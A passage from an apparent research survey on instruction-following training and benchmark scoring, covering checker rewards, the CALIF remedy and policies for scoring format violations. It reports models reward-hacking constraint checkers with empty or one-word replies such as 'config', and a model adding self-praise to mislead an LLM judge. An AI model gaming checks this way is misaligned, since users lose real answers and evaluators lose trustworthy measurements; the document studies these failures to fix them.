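In their introduction, Pyatkin and colleagues report that training raised Tülu 3 8B from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. These figures come from different checkpoints. The scores of 82.4 and 28.9 belong to the finished Tülu 3, but the new training started from the version before its last round of reinforcement learning. Three tables in the paper also give the trained Tülu's IFBench score as 44.6, and one of them lists 45.9 for a Qwen2.5 model. The like-for-like comparison is therefore:

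| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on checkers | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| After training on checkers | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

The gains on IFEval and IFBench are slightly larger than the introduction suggests, but the AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third. AlpacaEval's requests have no added constraints, so the training also made replies to ordinary requests worse.

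In one extreme case, the prompt is a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The reply must also contain at least 972 words, six highlighted passages and keywords such as "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model's reply repeats the keywords in bold over and over and never attempts the problem.

The small change on GSM8K may hide some damage to mathematical reasoning. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on constraints, then gave them up to 32 attempts at each competition problem. As training went on, the models solved fewer problems when allowed anywhere from four to 32 attempts, and their replies more often began with an answer instead of a derivation. When the researchers controlled how replies opened, the chance of finding a right answer changed, so the new openings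 were at least partly responsible. This fits the format-tax results, in which models lost accuracy when they had to answer before reasoning.

Training the model on mathematics afterwards only partly repaired the damage. After 20 steps, the model still failed all 32 attempts on 50.8% of the problems, down from 65.6%. GRPO had little to learn from, because it learns only from problems on which some replies succeed and others fail, and the share of those had dropped from 33.6% to 1.6%. Wei and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so the exact figures could differ in another run.

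### Compliance and quality in frontier models

Yoon and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in current frontier models. They measured constraint satisfaction with IFBench's loose prompt-level score. To measure response quality, they had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate how well each reply answered the request from 1 to 10, and averaged the ratings. Models with higher constraint satisfaction tended to have lower response quality. All the models answered well when given the request alone. Quality fell when the prompt included a constraint, and fell most for the models with the highest constraint scores.

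In the clearest example, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a request with a full explanation that scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which scored 2.00. IFBench counts this reply as a success. Artificial Analysis ranks models on instruction following by IFBench's constraint score alone, so replies like this receive full credit in its ranking.

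A correlation across models can't show what caused the lower quality, because the models differ in many other ways. Comparing one model before and after training is better evidence. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of checkpoints from Olmo 3, another open model family from the Allen Institute. In each pair, the checkpoint after RLVR satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on those models, gives more favourable results. During reinforcement learning, its 7B reasoning model's IFBench score rose from 28.3 to 41.6, and its AlpacaEval score rose slightly, from 50.6 to 52.1. The developers mixed constraints with mathematics, code and general chat in this stage. The mixture may have kept replies to ordinary requests from getting worse, which Tülu's training on constraints alone did not. It apparently didn't do the same for replies to prompts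 that contained a constraint.

### Five controlled training runs

Olmo's mixed training makes it hard to isolate the effect of the checkers, so Yoon and colleagues ran their own training experiment. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without thinking, and Tülu 3 8B on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints. On average over the five configurations, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while response quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in every configuration.

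One user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, as a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model listed the four words with "!?!?" before each and defined none of them. Another user asked for an explanation of a Python function that used no word more than five times. The trained model replied "config". Google Research's IFEval script fails an empty reply, but a rule like that can't catch a one-word reply.

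Constraints on individual words, such as a limit on repetition, showed the largest gain in compliance, the largest loss of quality and a marked drop in length. Pyatkin and colleagues' training raised Tülu's pass rate on these constraints from 7.0% to 48.1%. At least some of that increase probably came from shorter replies, which made the constraints easier to meet.

### Other explanations for the lower quality

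Some IFBench constraints rule out a good answer. One is "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests." Another requires the model to repeat the request with its first word changed and not answer it. A third requires the reply to contain only a copied span of words. A model that complies perfectly should get the lowest quality rating, because the judge rates the reply against the request alone. If IFBench's 300 prompts were spread evenly over its 58 constraint types, about 16 would have one of these three constraints. Even if ratings fell from 10 to 1 on all 16, average quality would drop by only about half a point, compared with the observed drop of 1.55.

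Many other constraints allow an answer but limit how good it can be. Nobody can write a good summary in which each word begins with the next letter of the alphabet. To test whether such limits explain the loss in quality, Yoon and colleagues looked at prompts on which the model passed the checker both before and after training. Quality still fell by 1.26 points on average. The constraints can't explain this drop, because the model had met them with better answers before training. On the Python question, for example, it had explained the function in three sentences, passed the checker and scored 7. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts that the model failed before training and passed afterwards, and some of this larger drop may be an unavoidable effect of complying.

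The training data may also have encouraged models to ignore requests. Three of the 29 new constraint types that Pyatkin and colleagues wrote for training tell the model to copy text instead of answering or following it. Yoon and colleagues trained on data from the same set. A model rewarded for not answering those prompts might learn not to answer others, although neither group tested this by training without these constraints.

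The judge may also mark down a short answer that would have satisfied the user, because its instructions include depth and creativity among the criteria. Human ratings from a related experiment make it unlikely that this explains the whole loss. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added simple bans, such as no commas or no use of "the", to 40 requests for explanations and advice. Ten people compared three models' replies with and without the bans, not knowing which were which. They rated the constrained replies 17% to 47% less comprehensive, close to the judges' figures. In a separate check of eight of the requests using GPT-4o, the constrained replies kept only about half of the factual claims in the unconstrained ones.

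Judging replies one at a time can also hide a loss of quality. The bans seemed to lower the quality of Llama 3.1 8B's replies by 3.5% when a judge rated each reply alone, but by 23.4% when it compared the constrained and unconstrained replies side by side. A short reply can look fine when there is no fuller reply to show what it left out. Yoon and colleagues' main scores come from judging replies one at a time, so they may understate the loss.

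However, the same experiment weakens the evidence from frontier models. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models, most from 2024 or earlier and none chosen for having been trained on checkers, and found that constraints lowered quality in all seven. Banning only a conversational opener cut Qwen2.5-7B's average reply from 448 words to 113. A drop in quality after adding a constraint is therefore not enough to show reward hacking. DeepSeek's five numbers could have the same cause as Qwen's short replies, and only a comparison before and after training can distinguish that cause from reward hacking.

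Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues describe the loss as a planning failure. When the models answered freely and then rewrote the answer to obey the ban, Llama's replies kept 96% of their original length, compared with 49% when it had to obey from the start. The rewriting prompt also included an instruction to stay comprehensive, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Still, the models could write longer replies that obeyed the ban.

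The controlled runs used models with at most eight billion parameters. Larger models may find it easier to satisfy a constraint and answer the request together, which would reduce the advantage of the shortcut. But they may also be better at finding shortcuts. The frontier results are consistent with reward hacking in large models, but outsiders don't have the checkpoints needed to test this.

### A bonus for replies that fit the request

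To find what the checker reward leaves out, Yoon and colleagues start from Bayes' rule. For a request *x*, constraints *c* and a reply *r*:

*p*(*r* | *x*, *c*) = *p*(*c* | *r*, *x*) × *p*(*r* | *x*) / *p*(*c* | *x*).

The denominator is the same for every reply, so a good reply needs both factors in the numerator to be high. The checkers stand in for *p*(*c* | *r*, *x*), which is high when the reply meets the constraints. The checker reward leaves out *p*(*r* | *x*), which is high when the reply is a likely response to the request alone.

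Yoon and colleagues estimate this missing factor with a frozen copy of the model from before training. The program gives the copy the request without the constraints and records the probability the copy assigns to each token of the reply. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities is the reply's likelihood score, ℓ. A reply such as "config" gets a very low score, because the copy would hardly ever respond to the request that way.

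Simply rewarding a high ℓ doesn't work, as their experiments show, because repetitive text is also very predictable. Their method, CALIF, therefore compares ℓ with two reference values computed before training. The lower value, ℓ₀, is the score of a reply that the original model wrote with the constraints in the prompt. The upper value, ℓ₁, is the score of a reply it wrote to the request alone. If ℓ₀ is no greater than ℓ₁, the reward is:

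- *V* if ℓ < ℓ₀
- *V* + *α* if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and *V* > 0
- 0 in all other cases

The bonus *α* was 0.1 in the main experiments. If ℓ₀ is −1.6 and ℓ₁ is −1.0, a full answer that meets every constraint and scores −1.3 earns 1.1, while "config", at −6, earns 1. A reply that repeats one phrase and scores −0.5 earns nothing. Even a small bonus matters because GRPO compares replies to the same prompt, and when all of them pass the checkers, only the bonus distinguishes them.

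Averaged over the five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64% and left quality almost unchanged, at 4.59 compared with 4.51. It also did well on prompts that the models had passed both before and after training, where quality rose by 0.01 points instead of falling by 1.26. But CALIF achieved only 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction that the plain checker reward produced, since

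(34.64 − 26.98) / (44.93 − 26.98) ≈ 0.43.

Tests on three benchmarks with written criteria for both the content and form of a reply suggest that the larger gain was of limited use. CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, and the plain checker reward beat them in 14.

Yoon and colleagues removed parts of the method in further runs with Qwen3-1.7B:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average ℓ | Tokens per reply |
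|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checkers only | 41.44% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| Bonus that rises with likelihood, no bounds | 36.78% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |

Without the lower bound, replies like "config" get the bonus too, and the result is almost the same as with checkers alone. Without the upper bound, the model can get the bonus for very predictable text. Quality drops by about half a point and replies get longer. With neither bound, the model fills its replies with repeated phrases, and quality is even lower than with checkers alone.

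CALIF has two weaknesses that may explain some of its results. A passing reply that ignores the request still earns 1, while a full answer that breaks its only constraint earns 0, so the method reduces the incentive to neglect the request but doesn't remove it. The upper bound can also penalize good replies. If a constraint barely changes how the model would answer, a new reply is about as likely to score above ℓ₁ as below it, and every reply above it earns 0. Yoon and colleagues tried bounds based on eight sampled replies instead of one and got similar results, so the choice of sample matters little.

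### Preference models and judges as rewards

Pyatkin and colleagues had already proposed the simpler remedy of bringing back a reward model alongside the checkers. A reply that meets at least one constraint gains 1 point if the reward model's score is above 7 and loses 0.5 points if it isn't. With this reward, Tülu scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, close to its original 33.5, but its IFEval score fell from 92.2 to 86.1 and its IFBench score from 44.6 to 30.

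CALIF left Tülu with almost the same IFBench score, 29.78%. When Yoon and colleagues gave the bonus for a high rating from an LLM judge instead, Tülu scored 28.11% with its original version as the judge and 26.89% with a stronger model. All these runs began from the checkpoint that had scored 25.5 before training. The comparison is rough because the training settings differed, but every reward that also took account of the answer left Tülu within about five points of where it started. Much of the 19-point gain from checkers alone may therefore have depended on neglecting the request.

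Training with the stronger judge produced the best answers, with a quality score of 5.43 for Tülu against 5.23 with CALIF. This comparison favours the judge because training and evaluation used the same rating instructions. CALIF was ahead on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu and 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B with thinking, and it needs no second model.

A stricter option is to give no reward unless the reply also does what the user wanted. In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) have a language model extract the intent of the instruction and decide whether the reply fulfils it. The reward is 1 only if this check and all the others pass. They measured hacking separately, with trap prompts that never affected the reward. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>", and a reply that just copies "<<title>>" counts as a hack. With script-based checkers alone, the hack rate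 reached 65.7% during training. In their main comparison, the intent check reduced the hack rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. A version without the check scored 90.0% on IFEval despite a high hack rate, so IFEval didn't reveal the problem.

Models can also learn to exploit a judge. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick with a judge and a list of criteria. In early experiments, the model began adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, which sometimes misled the judge. The researchers trained a better judge and added two criteria, one against self-praise and one against replies that break off, and report that this solved the problem. Other shortcuts may be harder to identify in advance. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites work in which models literally satisfied a list of criteria while the overall quality of their replies fell.

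Combining checkers and judges can improve compliance without an obvious loss elsewhere. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used code to check constraints on length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model to judge constraints on matters such as style and content. After this training, an early version of Tülu rose from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval and from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval. It had not yet had preference training, so its AlpacaEval score had plenty of room to rise. A Qwen model trained the same way slipped from 16.6 to 15.5 on AlpacaEval. Judging took about 80% of the training time.

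The easiest remedy is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's token probabilities move away from the original ones. This doesn't seem to be enough, because the penalty limits all change, including the change that training is meant to produce. When Yoon and colleagues made the penalty strong enough to restore Qwen3-1.7B's original quality of 3.98, constraint satisfaction was 23.00%, less than a percentage point above where it had started. Wei and colleagues found a similar trade-off between constraints and mathematics.

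### What a pass is evidence of

A pass shows that the reply has the required form. It is evidence that the model can follow the constraint while doing the task only if the reply also does the task. The one-word reply "config" meets a limit on repeated words because it has no other words to repeat, so its pass is almost no evidence that the model could keep to the limit in a full answer.

Reporting an average quality score next to the pass rate helps, but it doesn't show how many replies succeed at both. Suppose a model passes the checker on 83% of prompts and answers the request adequately on 80%. If every inadequate answer passes the checker, the model does both on only 63% of prompts. If every reply that fails the checker is also an inadequate answer, it does both on 80%. To find the actual rate, an evaluator has to judge the answer and the constraint on the same reply.

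A judge also has to allow for the constraint when deciding whether an answer is adequate. A user who asks for "yes" or "no" and gets "no" has a complete answer, even if a judge who saw only the question would have wanted three paragraphs. If a prompt tells the model to ignore the request and output one sentence, that sentence is all the user asked for. The judge therefore needs to see the whole prompt and decide whether the reply answers the request as well as the constraint reasonably allows.

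## How a violation should be scored

After judging whether each reply is correct and whether it has the required format, an evaluator must turn the two judgements into a score. The evaluator can give a badly formatted reply zero, extract its answer and grade that, exclude the reply, or report content and compliance separately. Published tests use all four policies, and the choice can change which model ranks first.

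### One test with three winners

Suppose that three models answer the same 1,000 questions in a required format. These counts are invented:

| Model | Right and compliant | Right, not compliant | Wrong, compliant | Wrong, not compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 600 | 250 | 100 | 50 |
| Q | 770 | 10 | 210 | 10 |
| R | 690 | 10 | 60 | 240 |

P gets 850 answers right and complies 700 times, Q gets 780 right and complies 980 times, and R gets 700 right and complies 750 times.

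| Model | Violations score zero | Content recovered | Violations left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 600 / 1,000 = 60% | 850 / 1,000 = 85% | 600 / 700 ≈ 86% |
| Q | 770 / 1,000 = 77% | 780 / 1,000 = 78% | 770 / 980 ≈ 79% |
| R | 690 / 1,000 = 69% | 700 / 1,000 = 70% | 690 / 750 = 92% |

Each model ranks first once. P's gap of 25 points between the first two columns is smaller than the 30 points that Llama-3 70B lost on mathematics under an ordinary scorer, so the example isn't extreme. Reporting accuracy and compliance separately would give no overall winner, because P is right most often but Q complies most often.

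### Scoring a violation as zero

Scoring a violation as zero makes most sense when software uses the reply directly. A program that pays invoices can't use a reply without an "amount" field, even if the right amount appears in a sentence elsewhere. This policy also takes little effort to apply, because nobody has to work out what the model meant.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products or planning a trip. The agent is shown the required output format, works on the live web and submits its files. A judge scores each component from 1 to 5, but an output that violates the format gets 0 on every component. This is a harsher penalty than the one for missing work, because a component the agent leaves out still gets a 1. A task passes only if the weighted score reaches 85% and no component scores below 3, so one format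 violation fails the whole task.

Huang and colleagues rerun any attempt interrupted by a timeout or an execution error until they have one clean run, but they give zero to a run that finishes without a valid output file. This happened in 7.1% of runs for six low-cost configurations (a configuration is a model with its agent software and settings) and in 0.3% of runs for four of the strongest. With 77 tasks per configuration, that is about 33 runs out of 462 and one out of 308. Giving these runs zero therefore hardly affects the top of the ranking, and a more lenient policy could raise the low-cost group's average pass rate by at most about seven percentage points.

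Agents received these zeros for different faults. Some stopped without writing the file, while on one task about a venture portfolio, Qwen3.7-Plus wrote a file that lacked a required field. The format exists partly so that the benchmark's programs can check the work, and a person who wanted the portfolio might have found the rest of the file useful. In such a case, a zero measures whether the output suits the test software more than whether it suits the user. The missing field is still a real lapse, even if a zero for the whole task overstates it, because the agent had access to the format and could have checked its file before submitting it.

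### Recovering the answer

When a test measures knowledge or reasoning, it is better to recover the answer from a response that breaks the format. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that keeping to a format is an important ability in its own right, but argue that it shouldn't distort the measurement of other abilities, such as factual knowledge, mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. A model that ignores an instruction to end with "Final answer:" is harder to score, but its mathematics is no worse.

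Recovering an answer from a badly formatted reply requires interpretation, however. "C) 12 metres" clearly means option C, but "probably B, or C if the walls are thick" may not be choosing either. A language model used to settle such cases may share the misunderstandings of the model it grades, because they are the same kind of system. Evaluators can limit this problem by deciding, before they see any replies, to count an answer only if the reply commits to it.

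A recovered score can also mislead a developer. P's 85% is the best result in the example, but a program with a strict parser could read only 700 of P's 1,000 replies. And if the required format made the model's answer itself worse, recovery doesn't undo that.

### Leaving unreadable replies out

Excluding a failed attempt is fair when the failure has nothing to do with the model or the question. If a server crashes at random, the remaining replies are still a fair sample. Even then, rerunning the lost attempts is better because it keeps the full set of questions.

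Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, describe excluding replies for a different reason. They tested 53 models on 14 simple tasks, such as sorting a list or adding up its numbers. The prompt required the answer in a LaTeX box. The extractor looked there first, then for phrases such as "the answer is", then in code blocks and finally in the last lines of the reply. In a manual check of 500 replies, it succeeded on 98.7%. Of the failures inspected, 47% contained contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens, and 22% were pathological outputs, such as one character repeated endlessly.

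Srivastava and colleagues justify leaving these failures out of the accuracy figures by calling them "genuine model issues rather than parser limitations", but that is a reason to count them. When a parser misses a good answer, leaving the reply out avoids blaming the model for it. But a model that repeats one character forever has failed to add up the numbers, and excluding that reply raises its score. The paper's pseudocode also contradicts the exclusion, because it adds every reply to the total, which would count unreadable ones as wrong. At a failure rate of 1.3%, the choice changes the score of a model with 80% accuracy by only about one point. It would matter much more for a model that often fails to stop.

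The size of the distortion depends on how often the excluded replies are right. If *c* is the share of compliant replies, *a* the accuracy on those replies and *b* the accuracy on the rest, then:

overall accuracy = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

Exclusion reports *a* alone, which equals the overall accuracy only if *a* and *b* are the same or there are no violations. For P they are close, at 86% and 83%, so exclusion changes its score by less than a point. For R they are 92% and 4%:

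0.75 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.70

R breaks the format almost only on questions it can't answer. This can happen when a hard question leads to long reasoning that hits the token limit, or when an uncertain model hedges instead of choosing an option. Excluding those replies gives R an easier test than the other models took. Comparing the three models only on questions that all of them answered in a readable format would give them the same test, but it would drop many of the hardest questions.

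If nobody can recover the excluded answers, an evaluator can still calculate limits on each model's accuracy by counting those answers as all wrong, then as all right. This puts P between 60% and 90%, Q between 77% and 79%, and R between 69% and 94%. The ranges overlap, so the evaluator can't tell from the readable replies alone which model is most accurate.

### Accuracy and F1 on the same replies

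*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses both zero scores and exclusion. It tests models on Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the formal statement means the same as the mathematician's original. Models must judge whether the two match in 197 cases, 110 of which are mismatched.

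Qiu and colleagues tried two prompts. "Direct" requires a single word, "aligned" or "misaligned". "ReForm" requires a JSON object containing a multi-stage analysis and the verdict. The parser accepts a code fence around the JSON, but it doesn't repair broken JSON or infer a verdict from the explanation.

They count a reply without a valid verdict as wrong when they calculate accuracy. They leave it out of F1, which combines two shares: how many of the reported misalignments are real, and how many of the real ones the model reports. For Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, the two measures favour different prompts:

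| Prompt | Valid verdicts | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 188 of 197 | 49.2% | 0.326 |
| ReForm | 42 of 197 | 13.7% | 0.667 |

The published figures are detailed enough to work out the counts behind them. With Direct, Gemma correctly reported 22 misalignments, missed 82 and raised nine false alarms. Six more misaligned cases got no valid verdict. With ReForm, it correctly reported 15, missed 11 and raised four false alarms, while 84 got no valid verdict. The prompt with twice the F1 therefore led Gemma to find fewer of the real errors. If the missing verdicts count as misses, the order reverses:

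F1 for Direct = 2 × 22 / (2 × 22 + 9 + 88) ≈ 0.31

F1 for ReForm = 2 × 15 / (2 × 15 + 4 + 95) ≈ 0.23

Qiu and colleagues warn readers not to treat Gemma's higher F1 as an improvement on the full set. They also publish the number of valid verdicts next to both measures, and nobody could have made this correction without that number.

The totals don't establish why so many verdicts were missing. Overlong inputs can explain only a few, because the ReForm prompts were about 500 tokens longer on average and Gemma gave 188 valid verdicts with the shorter prompt. Malformed JSON is a likely cause, but timeouts and replies cut off at the token limit would produce the same totals. To fix the problem, an evaluator would have to sort the 155 failures by cause.

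### Reporting content and compliance separately

In *WORTH Benchmark*, Zou and Xu (2026) gave models two original mystery stories with numbered sentences. The models had to pick out the key clues, name the characters involved in the killing, and return both in a JSON object with seven fields, with no other text.

Of 70 runs, 47 complied fully. Zou and Xu could still score the content of another 20, which had text around the JSON object or broken JSON in which the selections were legible. Scoring those 20 runs as zero would have discarded what they showed about the models' detective work, a serious loss when each model reads each story only five times.

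Zou and Xu excluded the last three runs. In one, the selections couldn't be read as a list of sentence numbers. The other two had valid JSON but cited sentences 207 and 146 of a story with 134 sentences. Those two are arguably content errors, since the model cited evidence that doesn't exist, and a scorer could have ignored the invented sentence and graded the rest.

Scoring a violation as zero penalises it only if a typical reply scores more than zero. The test deducts points for accusing the wrong characters, and on the second story, 28 of the 37 scored runs ended below zero. Kimi K3 averaged −8.0 over its four scored runs, so scoring its excluded run as zero would have raised its average to −6.4.

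Separate figures are less convenient for a ranking, but publishing all four counts, as in the first table of the example, lets a reader calculate the result under any of the other policies.

### What the score claims to measure

A program can't use a reply that breaks its required format, but punctuation shouldn't affect a score meant to measure knowledge of chemistry. These requirements conflict only when a single score has to cover both formatting and knowledge.

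Suppose a model gives the right formula for a compound but puts it in a code fence that the prompt prohibited. The reply is a success if the score is meant to show that the model knows chemistry, but it may be a failure if the score is meant to show that the model can fill a laboratory's database without supervision. Readers will take a published chemistry test score as a measure of chemistry knowledge, so a scorer that rejects the reply is measuring something else.

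| Claim | Score that tests it | Best model in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the subject | Share of answers that are right, after recovery | P |
| The model follows format instructions | Share of replies that comply | Q |
| A program can use the model's replies directly | Share that are right and compliant | Q |
| A reply in the right format is likely to be right | Accuracy among compliant replies | R |

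Exclusion does answer a real question, then, as long as nobody calls the result the model's accuracy on the whole test.

Even when a program consumes the output, scoring violations as zero may not identify the best model. A program can detect a broken reply and try again or pass it to a person, but it will use a wrong answer in the right format without noticing. Q produces 210 of those and R only 60. Let a usable right answer be worth 1, a broken reply 0 and an undetected wrong answer −*k*. The totals are then

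Q: 770 − 210*k*

R: 690 − 60*k*

and R is better whenever *k* is greater than 80/150, or about 0.53. For a program that pays invoices, one wrong payment could easily cost more than one right payment is worth.

The test's parser should also match the one in the developer's program. Many programs remove code fences or retry after an error. For these programs, an evaluator who gives zero for an object in a code fence on the first attempt is measuring a stricter system than the one the developer will run. This argument doesn't apply to a test such as IFEval, which is meant to measure compliance itself.

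### Inability, non-compliance or scorer error

A scoring policy determines how many points to deduct for a violation, but not what caused it. A few easy checks can help show whether the model couldn't comply, the model could have complied but didn't, or the scorer misread the reply.

| Check | Inability | Non-compliance | Scorer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the prompt state the format clearly? | Yes | Yes | Often not |
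| Does a reminder or an example fix it? | No | Often | Only if it happens to reveal what the scorer accepts |
| Does it recur across samples? | Nearly always | Sometimes, or always if the habit is strong | Whenever the model writes the same kind of reply |
| Would the intended reader accept the reply? | No | No | Yes |

For the first check, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, published a rubric in July 2026. It grades how ambiguous a test's required answer format is:

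| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The prompt specifies the expected format precisely |
| 1 | The prompt specifies a format but leaves minor ambiguities |
| 2 | The format is unclear or missing, even if the scorer tolerates some variation |
| 3 | The ambiguity makes a functionally correct answer fail |

Mohl and colleagues found format problems in several well-known tests. In CORE-Bench, agents reproduce published research results and report details of them. In one task the expected answer is the colour "blue", and the scorer rejects "light blue" and the code for a matching shade. Other tasks require an exact number without stating how many digits to give. In SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair bugs in real software, some reasonable repairs failed because they didn't meet unstated expectations, such as a directory name. A lower score on these tasks may not reflect the agent's ability.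 In KernelBench, one part of the prompt calls for only the final code and another for code that compiles and works, which the human graders treated as a potential problem rather than a clear one.

People still have to read the prompts to find such faults. Mohl and colleagues also built AI scanners to look for them. On the test set, GPT-5.4 found an estimated 25% of the format problems that human graders recognised, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 45%. Combining their flags raised this to 61%, but about 70% of the combined flags were wrong. These estimates are rough because the graders had confirmed only 20 cases.

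If the format is clear, the evaluator can test whether the model is able to follow it by repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt or adding a sample reply. If the violation disappears, the model was able to comply. A violation that persists is weaker evidence of inability, because another wording might still work, as it did for Claude Haiku 4.5 on exact word counts. Evaluators should give every model in a comparison the same reminder and report the results in a separate column, since they come from a different prompt.

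Repeated sampling can show that a model is able to comply, but it can't easily show that a model is unable to. If a model complies with probability *q* on each independent attempt, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *q*)¹⁰. This is still 5% when *q* is 0.26, so ten failures rule out only compliance rates above roughly a quarter. A faulty scorer can produce the same run of failures, so someone also has to read the replies.

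The person reviewing a reply for a violation needs the whole prompt but not the scorer's verdict. If the output is meant for software, that software should check the reply instead, since it may reject a reply that a person can read.

The same reply can warrant different scores depending on what the test measures. Llama-3 70B, for example, usually left out the required ending when it solved competition problems, although it rarely did so on multiple-choice tests. A compliance test should count the omission as a failure, but if a mathematics test marks a correct answer wrong because the ending is missing, that is a scoring artefact.

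### Tests of dangerous abilities

Developers and governments test whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A score that is too low on these tests could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without enough protection, whereas on most other tests it is just unfair to the model.

Suppose that a developer will add safeguards if a model scores 80% or more. Model P scores 60% if violations count as zero and 85% if the evaluator recovers their content. The higher score matters when the danger comes from information, because someone can misuse an answer in any format they can read. If some replies remain unreadable, the evaluator should also report the upper limit, which is the score if all of those replies were correct. For P, this is 90% when nobody can recover any of its violations. Excluding replies is unsafe here because it can make the score too high or too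 low, depending on whether the excluded replies were worse or better than the rest.

Format errors can limit the danger from an agent that acts alone, since it can't break into a network with malformed commands. But a better prompt, a second attempt or constrained decoding may fix the errors, and all of these take fewer resources than training a model. An evaluator should try them before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

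Unclear instructions affect these tests too. In CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, an agent succeeds if it achieves any of several exploits, one of which is to "modify the data in the database as much as possible". In the study by Mohl and colleagues, both the scanners and the human graders identified such criteria as potentially ambiguous. An agent might stop after changing one record because the instruction doesn't specify how much is enough, and a failing mark would then understate what it could do.

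Refusals can also look like wrong answers. Mohl and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute audit of 6,390 transcripts, which found that one model had refused about 30% of its tasks by submitting the refusal through the tool meant for answers. A scorer that only compares submissions with the right answer would record these refusals as failed attempts. Evaluators should count them separately because they are evidence about the model's willingness, and a user might find a way around them.

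### Guidance from institutions

Official guidance on automated tests is still new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models with automated benchmarks. According to the notice, consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

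A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), which Singapore's AI Safety Institute published on its website in July, excludes the interpretation of results, so it doesn't settle what a format failure means. For the additional problems of testing agents, it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and an example protocol by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents.

The rubric by Mohl and colleagues suggests that if a prompt gets a grade of 3, the evaluator should correct the prompt or the scorer before counting the failure against a model.

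### The five replies under each policy

The prompt about Australia's capital required the city's name only, in lowercase. This table shows the result of applying each policy to the five replies, with every violation treated as unreadable in the exclusion column.

| Reply | Score zero | Recover | Exclude | Separate: right | Separate: compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: `canberra` | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
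| B: `Canberra` | 0 | 1 | Left out | Yes | No |
| C: preamble, then `canberra` | 0 | 1 | Left out | Yes | No |
| D: `**canberra**` | 0 or 1 | 1 | Left out or 1 | Yes | Open to dispute |
| E: `sydney` | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Result | 20% or 40% | 80% | 50% or 67% | 80% | 40% or 60% |

The same five replies can therefore score from 20% to 80%. The score under exclusion depends heavily on the extractor. An extractor as flexible as Srivastava and colleagues' could probably parse all five replies, so no replies would be excluded and the score would also be 80%.

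The prompt for reply D, for example, doesn't mention markup, which is a minor ambiguity and deserves a 1 under the rubric. If the scorer rejects D although the intended reader would accept it, the grade rises to 3. Adding "plain text, no markup" to the prompt would remove the dispute, and a model that still wrote asterisks would clearly have broken the constraint.

### A reporting checklist

An evaluator who publishes a score should include:

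- the claim that the score is meant to support, such as knowledge of a subject or reliability in a particular program
- the full prompt, with any format instructions, reminders and sample replies
- the token limit, the reasoning setting, the number of attempts and any constrained decoding
- the policy for violations, and whether the evaluator chose it before seeing the results
- the number of replies in each of the four groups: right and compliant, right but not compliant, wrong but compliant, and neither
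- separate counts of refusals, timeouts, cut-off replies and malformed replies, with the treatment of each
- the number of replies behind every percentage, especially for measures such as F1 that may leave some out
- the extractor's code or the judge's model and instructions, with error rates from a hand-checked sample for each model
- any change in the ranking under another reasonable policy
- for tests of dangerous abilities, the score after recovery and the upper limit if every unreadable reply were a success
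- the raw replies, unless publishing them would be unsafe, so that others can score them again
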